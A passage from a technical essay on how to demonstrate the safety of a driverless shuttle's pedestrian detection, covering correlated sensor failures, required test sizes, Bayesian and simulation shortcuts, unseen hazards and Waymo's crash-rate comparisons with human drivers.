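Independence would also mean far less testing. Testing the two channels together takes about 300,000 encounters without a joint miss. If the channels fail independently, the developer only has to show that each misses fewer than 1 person in 316, which takes about 1,170 encounters per channel without a miss. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, estimate that direct proof of better-than-human perception would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images. Two independent networks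 would reduce this to about 52 million, but a correlation of only 0.01 between their errors would raise it to 37 billion.

### Mobileye's argument

The best-known version of the argument comes from Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2017) set a target of one accident caused by the car's own errors per billion hours. Testing this directly would take more than a billion hours of driving, as much as 3.3 million cars do in a year. The paper instead proposes three subsystems based on different technologies. The car treats a situation as safe if at least two of the three classify it as safe.

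They don't assume full independence. For any two subsystems, they assume only that

**P(both fail) ≤ c × P(first fails) × P(second fails)**

for some constant c. A subsystem can miss a danger or report a "ghost", a danger that isn't there, which may cause hard braking in front of another car. If each subsystem makes each type of error with probability at most p, the vote goes wrong with probability at most 6cp², because there are three pairs of subsystems and two types of error. They conclude that about 100,000 examples would be enough instead of a billion.

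The derivation is correct, but its result depends on c, which is given no value. The paper supports the assumption by comparing how the sensors fail. Radar still works in bad weather, but metal objects can cause errors, while cameras have the opposite strengths. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but the paper predicts that the camera would miss objects and the lidar would report objects that aren't there, because of particles in the air. It adds that the car would drive slowly if fog affected a sensor.

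This seems plausible for radar but less so for lidar. Fog droplets that reflect a laser pulse also leave less light to reach a pedestrian and return, so the same fog could cause both false detections and missed pedestrians. Slowing down doesn't help if neither sensor ever detects the pedestrian.

Mobileye now calls its approach "True Redundancy". It built one development vehicle that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, each channel senses everything and builds a full model of the surroundings. Mobileye's *AV safety demands true redundancy* claims that separating the channels can reduce the data needed for validation from millions of hours to tens of thousands. When the first prototypes with both channels were on the road, Mobileye was more cautious, saying only that the design was "believed to deliver a higher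 mean time between failures".

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that combining camera, radar and lidar data into a single channel gives overlapping views but no independence. Keeping the channels separate at least makes it possible to count how often both fail, but the saving in validation data still depends on c being small.

### The same fog for both sensors

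The shuttle's c can be calculated. Suppose the camera and lidar fail independently within each kind of weather:

| Weather | Share of encounters | Both miss in this weather | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 0.00000001 | 9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Rain | 9% | 0.000001 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Fog | 1% | 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Total | 100% | | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

The total is 72 times the product of the averages, so c is 72, and the shuttle is ten times over its limit. Fog is a common cause, a single condition that degrades both channels. If the camera has missed someone, there is an 85% chance that the shuttle is in fog, and the lidar's chance of missing the same person rises from 0.00118 to about 0.085.

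The lidar is still worth having, since adding it to the camera makes a missed pedestrian about 12 times less likely. It also makes the depot rule much more effective. If the shuttle never runs in fog, the joint probability falls to 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, a hundredth of the limit. But if the visibility sensor misses one foggy crossing in ten, the probability rises to 1.0 × 10⁻⁵, which equals the limit.

Even within each kind of weather, assuming that the sensors fail independently may be too optimistic. Suppose half of the foggy encounters are in thin fog, where each sensor misses 1 person in 100, and half are in dense fog, where each misses 19 in 100. Each sensor's average miss rate in fog is still 0.1, but the probability that both miss a person in fog rises from 0.01 to 0.018. The total probability across all weather is now 1.8 × 10⁻⁴.

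### Hard inputs and diverse methods

Software engineers met this problem long before driverless cars. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a vote among the programs decides the output. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why the programs should be expected to fail together even if the teams never communicate. They gave each input x a difficulty θ(x), the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on it. Two versions developed separately then both fail on a random input with probability

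**E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)**

The first term is the product of the averages. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so any variation in difficulty makes joint failures more common than they would be under independence. When difficulty is measured by weather instead of by individual input, the shuttle's variance is 9.9 × 10⁻⁵, which accounts for almost all of the joint probability.

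Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to teams that use different methods, as the survey *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014) recounts. An input that is hard for method A may be easy for method B, so the variance becomes a covariance:

**P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)**

A covariance can be negative, in which case two channels fail together less often than they would if they were independent. Suppose the developer replaces the lidar with a radar that misses 1.3 people in 1,000 in clear weather but only 1 in 10,000 in rain or fog. Its average miss probability is also 0.00118, yet the probability that the radar and camera both miss a person is 2.3 × 10⁻⁷, more than 400 times lower than with the lidar. This is probably the best argument for Mobileye's choice to include radar. A developer should therefore choose the second sensor for how well it works where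 the first one fails, even if its average is no better.

Experiments support the pessimistic half of the theory. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities each write the same missile-launch program, and found that the programs failed together far more often than independence would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, running 48 programs on a million random inputs. On 429 of them, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected under independence. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

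Voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have fallen to about 0.3, judging by the study's expected figure. Results also varied widely between trios, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed.

### Common-cause factors and worst cases

Reliability engineers often summarise dependence with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures come from causes that disable both channels, and that the rest are independent:

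**P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²**

For the shuttle, p is 0.00118, and the total from the weather table corresponds to a β of 8.4%. To meet the limit, β would have to be below 0.7%. Gottschalk and colleagues derive nearly the same formula, ρp + p², where ρ is the correlation between the two channels' errors. When failures are rare, β and ρ are almost equal.

A β from one system may not apply to another, or even to the same system under different conditions. Keeping the shuttle out of fog lowers its β from 8.4% to about 0.04%, even though neither sensor changes. A developer who uses a typical β from a handbook could be wrong by a factor of hundreds.

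Without any assumption about dependence, the joint probability can be anywhere from almost zero to that of the more reliable channel:

**max(0, p_A + p_B − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(p_A, p_B)**

| Assumption about camera and lidar | P(both miss) | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Never miss the same person | 0 | None of it |
| Independent overall | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | One seventh |
| Independent within each kind of weather | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 10 times |
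| Independent within clear weather, rain, thin fog and dense fog | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 18 times |
| Always miss the same people | 0.00118 | 118 times |

In the worst case, the lidar adds nothing. The camera and radar would do better, but applying the upper bound to each kind of weather still gives 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the limit. The bounds are therefore safe to use but too wide to support the shuttle's safety case.

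Other summary measures can make redundancy look better than it is. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) uses "redundancy effectiveness", which is the improvement voting achieves divided by the improvement expected if failures were independent. For the camera and lidar, assuming their failures are independent within each kind of weather, this measure is 92%, even though the system is ten times over its limit.

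### What learned channels share

Learned components add common causes of failure when they share training data, labels or similar architectures. Two networks trained on the same recordings may both fail in situations the recordings don't include. If annotators overlooked people carrying mattresses, both networks learn to ignore those people, and a test labeled by the same annotators won't count the misses as errors. Networks with similar architectures may also make errors on the same images.

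Gottschalk and colleagues tested some of these causes on small image-recognition tasks. The errors of two networks trained on the same handwritten letters had a correlation of 0.71. Training the networks on separate halves of the data lowered the correlation to 0.58, whereas changing the architecture or the starting weights made almost no difference. The correlation was close to 1 for the images on which the networks were most confident. Wrong labels could produce the same pattern, but in either case agreement between two confident networks is weaker evidence than it appears.

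They also penalised networks during training for making the same mistakes. A mild penalty lowered the correlation to about 0.5 and improved the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point. A strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%.

Giving each network a different view worked better. Five networks shown three-dimensional digits from different angles had an average correlation of about 0.25. Each was wrong about a quarter of the time, and all five failed together on 3% of the digits, compared with the 0.1% expected if they were independent.

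Architecture mattered more for larger detectors. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, compared seven detectors on simulated driving images, counting both missed objects and false detections as errors. Two detectors from the same family, YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, shared about 77% of their errors, while FCOS and SSD, which have different designs, shared about 36%. Adding a different network also helped more than adding a camera. Two different networks with a single camera left about as many shared errors as one network with five cameras, all within 60 centimetres of the centre.

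### Camera and lidar on the same objects

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) report the most relevant measurements for the shuttle in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*. They ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same 187,544 labelled objects from nuScenes and recorded which objects each one found. The camera detector missed 53.6% and the lidar detector missed 39.8%. If the misses were independent, both detectors would have missed 21.3% of the objects, but they both missed 31.2%.

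The ratio of these two figures gives a c of about 1.5, compared with 72 for the shuttle. The lower value is not reassuring in itself, because c can't be much larger when errors are this common. With a camera miss rate of 53.6%, c would be only 1.9 even if the camera missed every object that the lidar missed. Within 10 metres, where both detectors are more accurate, c rises to 1.8.

A more useful comparison is how often the second channel fails when the first one does:

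| Channels | Errors of one shared by the other | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and lidar, all objects (Cao and colleagues) | 58% | 40% |
| Camera and lidar, within 10 metres (Cao and colleagues) | 28% | 16% |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n (Nagao and Machida) | 77% | 19% |
| FCOS and SSD (Nagao and Machida) | 36% | 20% |
| Two letter networks, same training data (Gottschalk and colleagues) | 74% | 9% |
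| Two letter networks, separate training data (Gottschalk and colleagues) | 62% | 10% |
| Shuttle, independent within each kind of weather | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| Most that the shuttle's limit allows | 0.85% | |

For camera and lidar, the table gives the percentage of the camera's misses in which the lidar also missed the object. These are errors in single images, not sustained misses. The study by Cao and colleagues also leaves out weather, the shuttle's main common cause. Still, every measured pair shared more errors than independence predicts, and none came near the 0.85% that the shuttle needs.

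Designers can remove some common causes. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) places a simpler perception path without AI beside the learned one, so the two can't share flaws in training data. But fog still affects both paths if they use the same sensors. BMW's Personal Pilot L3, described in *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), calculates safety constraints from each sensor channel separately and switches to a fallback path if the car's state violates two or more of them. The paper also notes that ISO 26262 lets developers lower the integrity level of redundant channels only if each channel meets the original safety requirement by itself.

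### Measuring dependence

Joint misses are hard to count because the vehicle's own log doesn't record them. If only the lidar detects a person, the log shows a disagreement that somebody can investigate, but if both sensors miss the person, the log looks the same as it would for an empty road.

Biologists have a similar problem when they estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. They can estimate how many animals escaped both rounds if being caught in one doesn't affect the chance of being caught in the other. For every 100 labelled objects in the nuScenes test, the camera alone found 8.6, the lidar alone found 22.4 and both found 37.8. The biologists' formula puts the number that neither found at 8.6 × 22.4 / 37.8, or about 5, but the true number was 31. The formula assumes the independence that the developer needs to test, so the developer needs another source of truth,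 such as human annotators or a roadside sensor.

That source must also cover a lot of encounters. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate how much data it takes to show that the correlation is low enough for the independence argument to work. Even if the true correlation is zero, the number of samples is roughly

**n ≈ 2.7 / tolerable joint failure probability**

at their lowest level of confidence. For the shuttle, this is 270,000 encounters, almost as many as the 300,000 needed to test both channels together. Proving independence therefore saves almost nothing compared with testing the pair directly.

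The same problem remains if the shuttle stays in its depot during fog. Its camera then misses about 1 pedestrian in 5,500, and the lidar must miss no more than 5.5% of those people. To show this with 95% confidence, the developer needs 53 camera misses in which the lidar detected the person every time, which would take about 290,000 encounters to collect. The developer could get camera misses sooner by staging difficult encounters on a test track, but would then need evidence that the lidar is equally good at detecting the people the camera misses in service.

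## What simulation and road experience can show

Several of the shortcuts examined so far lead back to a direct test of about 300,000 encounters with a pedestrian in the path. That figure comes from a short calculation. If the shuttle misses a pedestrian with probability p, independently in each encounter, the probability of no misses in n encounters is

**(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)**

Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, a shuttle with p greater than 3/n would have less than a 5% chance of getting through n encounters without a miss. After such a run, the developer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that

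**p ≤ 3/n**

For the limit of 1 × 10⁻⁵, n is 300,000, which takes 30 million crossings. If each shuttle makes 100,000 crossings a year, one shuttle would need 300 years and a fleet of 50 would need six years.

The shuttle also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. It passes 37% of the time if its true miss probability is a third of the limit, and 74% of the time if it is a tenth. A single miss raises the 3 in the formula to 4.7 and lengthens the test to 474,000 encounters. The developer must count that miss, because a shuttle exactly at the limit would have a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts if it could start again after every failed test.

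Testing for collisions directly takes fewer crossings. The target for the whole vehicle is 2 × 10⁻⁷ collisions per crossing, so 15 million crossings without a collision would be enough. However, they would not show whether each cause had stayed within its budget.

### An old argument about testing

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how many miles driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety on American roads. Human drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the driverless cars' death rate were close to the human rate, estimating it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

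Aviation engineers had the same problem much earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered failure rates such as one in a billion hours. By the formula above, demonstrating such a rate requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. They also rejected two shortcuts. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers fix faults, still need too much testing. Redundant programs would help only if they failed independently, and experiments can't establish that at such low rates.

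Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, using Bayesian reasoning. An observer who starts with every value of p equally plausible, and then sees n encounters without a miss, should give the next m encounters this probability of also having none:

**(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)**

When m equals n, the probability is about one half, so after 300,000 encounters without a miss, such an observer would give only even odds of another 300,000 without one. Anyone who expects the shuttle to go much longer than its test without a miss must be relying on other evidence.

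### Starting with prior evidence

Developers usually have evidence besides road experience, such as an analysis of the design or the record of a similar vehicle. Conservative Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with road experience. It starts from a partial prior belief, such as 90% confidence that the miss probability is at most 1 in a million. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to driverless cars.

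Let θ be the prior confidence that p is at most ε, and let L be the limit. Many prior distributions are compatible with that statement. The one that leaves the least confidence after a run without misses puts probability θ exactly at ε and the remaining 1 − θ just above L. This makes the good case as bad as the statement allows, and makes the bad case as hard as possible to detect by testing. Bayes' theorem then gives a minimum confidence that p is within the limit:

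**confidence ≥ θe^(−nε) / (θe^(−nε) + (1 − θ)e^(−nL))**

For 95% confidence, the number of encounters is

**n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (L − ε)**

Suppose the shuttle developer has 90% confidence in 1 in a million. Then 19 × 0.1/0.9 is 2.11, its logarithm is 0.747, and dividing by 9 × 10⁻⁶ gives about 83,000 encounters. That is 8.3 million crossings, which a fleet of 50 could complete in 20 months. Other prior statements give quite different results:

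| Prior confidence (θ) | Miss probability at most (ε) | Encounters without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 1 in a million | 21,000 |
| 90% | 1 in a million | 83,000 |
| 90% | 5 in a million | 149,000 |
| 80% | 1 in a million | 173,000 |
| 50% | 1 in a million | 327,000 |
| 10% | 1 in a million | 571,000 |

With 50% prior confidence, the method needs more encounters than the classical test. The two results are consistent because the classical 95% and the Bayesian 95% measure different things.

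The saving in the 90% case is less impressive given how much it depends on the prior. Before any road testing, the developer was already 90% sure that the shuttle was ten times better than required, and the 83,000 encounters raised confidence that it met the limit only from 90% to 95%. A classical test would need 2.3 million encounters without a miss to give the same 90% confidence that the shuttle was ten times better than required. The prior therefore has to come from another kind of evidence, and the worst-case calculation gives no protection if that evidence is weaker than the developer believes.

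A single miss also changes the worst case, because the least favourable prior then puts probability θ on a failure probability of zero. A miss is impossible at that value, so the confidence falls to zero. Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues avoid this by also assuming a minimum failure probability. With a minimum of 1 in 10 million, the developer in the 90% case would need about 541,000 encounters if one was a miss, compared with 83,000 if none were.

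### Reaching rare events in simulation

A simulator can run encounters faster than they occur on the road, but plain sampling is still slow. Estimating a collision probability of 1 × 10⁻⁵ to within 10% (one standard error) takes about 10 million runs, nearly all of which end without a collision.

Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the simulator and then corrects for the change:

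**estimate = (1/N) Σ I(xᵢ) f(xᵢ) / g(xᵢ)**

Here xᵢ is one of N simulated encounters, and I(xᵢ) is 1 if it ends in a collision and 0 otherwise. The probability of that encounter is f(xᵢ) in real traffic and g(xᵢ) in the altered simulation. Dividing f by g gives less weight to encounters that are more common in the simulation than in real traffic.

For example, suppose a pedestrian steps out late in 1 encounter in 10,000, and the shuttle then hits them one time in ten. The collision probability is 1 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter. If half of the simulated pedestrians step out late, each collision has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 1,900 runs, about 95 end in a collision, so the estimate is 95 × 0.0002/1,900, which is again 1 × 10⁻⁵. Its standard error is 10% of the estimate, the same as with 10 million plain runs.

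This works only if the developer knows which situations to make more common. Suppose that in 1 encounter in 500,000 a child runs out from between two parked vans and the shuttle always hits the child. This raises the true probability by 20%, from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. If the simulator leaves this situation at its natural frequency, there is less than a 1% chance that it occurs in 1,900 runs. The developer would report 1 × 10⁻⁵ with a small standard error and have no sign that anything was missing.

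Multilevel splitting, which Dong and colleagues use for rare classifier errors, doesn't need a new distribution. The developer could run 1,000 encounters and select the 100 in which the shuttle comes closest to the pedestrian. The 100th-closest approach sets a distance. The software copies each selected run from the moment it reaches that distance, gives each copy new random events, and repeats the process with a smaller distance. If one run in ten reaches the next distance each time, the estimated probability of reaching the fifth is 1 × 10⁻⁵. In the ideal case, about 5,000 runs give this estimate with a standard error of about 21%. The copies can differ only in what happens after they split. If the camera never detects a person in a dark coat, restarting the encounter partway through doesn't change the coat, so the first 1,000 runs must already contain enough such people.

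O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) applied importance sampling to a complete driving system, including its learned perception, in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. They used it to identify, step by step, the traffic behaviour that led to dangerous events on a simulated highway. Testing this way was 2 to 20 times faster than plain simulation, and 10 to 300 times faster than real driving for each processor used.

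Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) report much larger speed-ups, between 1,000 and 100,000 times, in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*. They trained the surrounding vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres when these matter most, and left uneventful moments out of the training data because they would have swamped the useful ones. They also drove a real automated car on test tracks while software added simulated traffic around it. The two sets of speed-ups aren't directly comparable, because plain sampling gets slower as events get rarer, which makes any alternative look faster by comparison.

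Newer simulators are designed to estimate an absolute crash rate. *TeraSim* (2025) tested the planner of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 episodes and estimated 4.16 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or one every 240 miles. This is about 2,000 times the human rate used for comparison. But the planner received the true positions of all surrounding objects and the true state of the traffic lights, so the test left out perception errors. A similar test of the shuttle would leave out the cause that accounts for half the failure budget.

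### From the simulator to the road

A simulator gives the probability of a collision in the simulator. To apply it to a street, the developer has to add something for the difference:

**road probability ≤ simulated probability + gap**

One way to measure the gap is to reproduce real encounters in the simulator and count those where the shuttle missed the person in the real encounter but detected them in the simulation. If there are none in m encounters, the gap is at most 3/m with 95% confidence. Suppose the simulated miss probability is 2 × 10⁻⁶. That leaves 8 × 10⁻⁶ for the gap, so m must be at least 375,000, which is more than the 300,000 encounters needed to test the shuttle without a simulator.

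To reduce road testing, the developer has to assume something about the simulator. For instance, the developer might argue that the real miss probability is at most five times the simulated one. A simulated probability of 2 × 10⁻⁶ would then be just low enough to meet a limit of 10⁻⁵. Evidence for the factor of five could come from more common events, such as short runs of missed frames, which happen often enough to count both in the simulator and on the road.

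However, a simulator that matches common events can still give the wrong probability for rare ones. If it drew each foggy frame independently, it would reproduce the camera's 20% miss rate but understate the chance of five misses in a row by a factor of about 300.

In *Learning Naturalistic Driving Environment with Statistical Realism*, Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) trained a traffic simulator on recordings of real vehicles. They also compared rare events, checking the simulator's crash rates and near misses against real data, including data from a busy roundabout. This is a much better check than whether the traffic looks right, but it covers only how other drivers behave and doesn't show that a simulated camera is realistic.

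Simulation is probably most convincing when it models the parts of an encounter that engineers understand well, such as braking and the geometry of parked vans, and uses perception errors taken from road recordings. It is also useful for finding failures, because the developer can recreate a simulated collision on a test track. A failure that appears on the track is real even if the simulator is not accurate in general.

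### Hazards that nobody has seen

Developers often test autonomous vehicles by driving until something goes wrong, fixing it and driving on. Philip Koopman argues in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that this process may never reach an acceptable level of safety if most of the risk comes from a very large number of surprises, each extremely rare.

Two versions of the shuttle show why. In both, 1 encounter in 100,000 involves a hazard that always causes a miss, and the developer fixes each kind of hazard perfectly the first time it appears.

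| | Few kinds of hazard | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 10 | 100,000 |
| Frequency of each kind | 1 in a million encounters | 1 in 10 billion encounters |
| Kinds found in 3 million encounters | 9 or 10 | 30 |
| Miss probability afterwards | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | still 1 × 10⁻⁵ |

The risk falls by 95% with ten kinds of hazard, but it hardly changes with the heavy tail, even after the developer has fixed 30 problems.

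The developer can get some idea of which case applies. A method that I. J. Good published in 1953, and credited to Alan Turing, estimates the total probability of the kinds that have not yet appeared:

**probability of unseen kinds ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of encounters**

In the heavy-tail case, each of the 30 hazards appeared once, so the estimate is 30/3,000,000, or 1 × 10⁻⁵, which is right. In the other case, only one or two of the ten kinds are likely to have appeared exactly once, so the estimate is about 5 × 10⁻⁷. But the estimate depends on what counts as a kind. A person carrying a mattress, one carrying a ladder and one carrying a cello could count as one kind of hazard or three.

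The 3/n bound still holds despite Koopman's objection, because it limits the total probability of a miss from every cause, including unnamed causes, as long as the test encounters follow the same distribution as later ones. A heavy tail weakens evidence more when that evidence starts from a list, such as a hazard analysis or a set of simulated scenarios. This includes the prior confidence in conservative Bayesian inference if it rests on such a list. A heavy tail in severity is a problem for the 3/n bound too, because the bound counts an accident that injures twenty people as one event.

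### Waymo's record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, now has enough miles for a statistical comparison with human drivers. In the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Waymo's own researchers, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse over 56.7 million miles, with a 95% interval from 39% to 99%. There were 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with an interval from 87% to 99%.

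*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American motor insurers. It compared 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same areas. The study is still a preprint, and it excludes motorways because Waymo's driverless cars did not operate on them at the time.

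| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| With a non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.40 (0.06–2.81) |

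The first row shows the 68% reduction that most news reports quoted. That figure has strong statistical support, but the results for pedestrians and cyclists are compatible with anything from a rate far below that of human drivers to one well above it.

The study's main judgement is which crashes to count. Companies had to tell the federal government about almost any contact, including scrapes that no human driver would report. Three researchers therefore read the description of each incident and decided whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes on public roads, they classed 25 as reportable, 39 as "maybe" and 308 as not reportable, and counted the "maybe" cases against Waymo.

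Counting only the 25 clear cases would make Waymo's rate 88% lower than the human one, while counting all 372 crashes would make it 83% higher. The second comparison would be unfair, since human drivers don't report every scrape. Waymo's rate would match the human one only if about 203 of the 372 crashes were reportable. That would mean the researchers had misjudged 139 of the 308 they left out, which seems unlikely.

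Waymo publishes more recent figures, covering 271.3 million miles to June 2026. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse. There were 7 injury crashes involving pedestrians, compared with 93 expected from the benchmark. If we treat the 93 as exact, a Poisson calculation gives a reduction of between about 84% and 97%, a far narrower range than Teoh and colleagues could get from a single crash.

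These rates also allow a rough check of the shuttle's target. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers works out at about 0.34 pedestrian injury crashes per million miles. If the shuttle meets a crossing every 500 metres, its target of 2 × 10⁻⁷ collisions per crossing equals 0.64 collisions per million miles, nearly twice the benchmark. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because not every low-speed collision causes an injury, but a developer who claimed a positive risk balance would have to explain the difference.

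### Which human drivers

Comparisons with human drivers depend as much on the benchmark as on the mileage. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues estimate that human drivers have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo estimates 6.71, more than five times as many. Waymo raises the police figures to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report, and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues make neither adjustment, and their San Francisco area includes Oakland and other surrounding places.

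This probably explains much of the gap between their results for the city, 35% fewer police-reportable crashes in one case and 90% fewer injury crashes in the other. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent judgements about which crashes are reportable may also contribute. Both benchmarks are defensible. Adjusting for location makes the comparison fairer, but it adds a model that outsiders have to trust and doesn't remove every difference. Crash rates are usually higher late at night, but Waymo acknowledges that it can't adjust for time of day because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages.

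Both studies also use the average driver as their benchmark. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating this average doesn't make a vehicle "safe", and that whether it drives as well as a person could is a separate and equally legitimate question. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that people often drive older cars, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking.

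Insurance data partly answer that objection. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) compared liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with claims against drivers of the latest cars. According to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. Compared with all drivers, the reductions were 88% and 92%, so newer technology in human-driven cars made little difference.

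Empty robotaxis also complicate comparisons of injury rates. Of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty Waymo, and these led to injuries less often. If they had caused injuries as often as the crashes with people on board, the reduction in injury crashes would have been roughly 74% instead of 81%. This effect won't disappear soon, because empty trips are still common. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Having fewer people at risk is a benefit, but Teoh and colleagues note that extra traffic from empty cars could reduce or reverse it.

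### Deaths and new cities

The evidence on deaths is much thinner. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. Human drivers in their data had 2.2 fatal crash involvements per 100 million miles. If Waymo were only as safe as those drivers, it would average about one over 50 million miles and have none a third of the time.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but the 275 million figure assumes no deaths. An Arizona newspaper article, *Data*, describes a death in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell, and a passing car then hit and killed the rider. Death counts normally include such crashes regardless of fault.

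With one fatal involvement in 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper bound on the rate would be 1.7 per 100 million miles, below the human rate of 2.2. With two, it would be 2.3, slightly above the human rate. One more fatal crash could therefore change whether the data show an improvement. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. The 95% reduction is for crashes causing "serious injury or worse", a category that includes fatal crashes but consists mostly of crashes that people survived.

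New cities have the same problem at first. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues had data from only 555,000 driverless miles, with two crashes. Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but two crashes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times it. In September 2025, Waymo made no comparison for Atlanta because it had too few miles. By June 2026, the mileage was 21 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta, and Waymo reported 84% and 87% fewer injury crashes. These results are encouraging about the earlier expansion, but they came only after the cars had carried passengers for months.

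The record applies to a new city only to the extent that the city resembles the earlier ones. Waymo says that the cities in its data have no significant snowfall, so the data contain almost no evidence about driving in snow. A record from clear streets would be just as incomplete for a shuttle that meets fog at 1 crossing in 100. Teoh and colleagues also warn against applying their results to other companies. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo because no other company publishes its driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for every company that reports crashes, but without mileage it can't show whether any company's vehicles crash less often than human drivers do.

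### Harms that leave no crash report

Driverless vehicles can cause harm without crashing. An opinion piece in Streetsblog USA lists driverless vehicles that block bike lanes, get in the way of emergency crews or pass school buses. A robotaxi that delays an ambulance by three minutes may contribute to a death. Koopman, as quoted by Infobae, says that combined safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases and minor incidents.

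Operators who look beyond collisions can also discover a serious weakness before it causes a crash. In May 2026, Waymo stopped using freeways in Phoenix and other cities because its cars had trouble with construction sites, according to *Data*, although federal records showed no such crashes in Phoenix.

The counting rules leave out some crashes too. Waymo includes a crash in its comparison only if something touched the Waymo vehicle, which keeps the comparison fair because police records for human drivers use the same rule. But if a stopped robotaxi forces a cyclist into the next lane and another car hits the cyclist, the crash doesn't count against Waymo.

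## Combining numbers and judgement in the argument

Even if the shuttle fleet's log shows 300,000 encounters with pedestrians and no misses, the developer's 95% confidence in the limit for missed detection depends on several assumptions. The log has to be accurate, which is doubtful if the annotators overlook the same people as the sensors. Later service has to involve similar encounters and the same software. The developer can support these assumptions with audits, comparisons and expert reviews, but somebody still has to judge whether that support is good enough and whether the list of assumptions is complete.

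Some researchers turn such judgements into numbers too and calculate how confident to be in the whole argument. Others prefer to leave them in words, because invented numbers can make a case look more certain than it is.

### What a 5% doubt can hide

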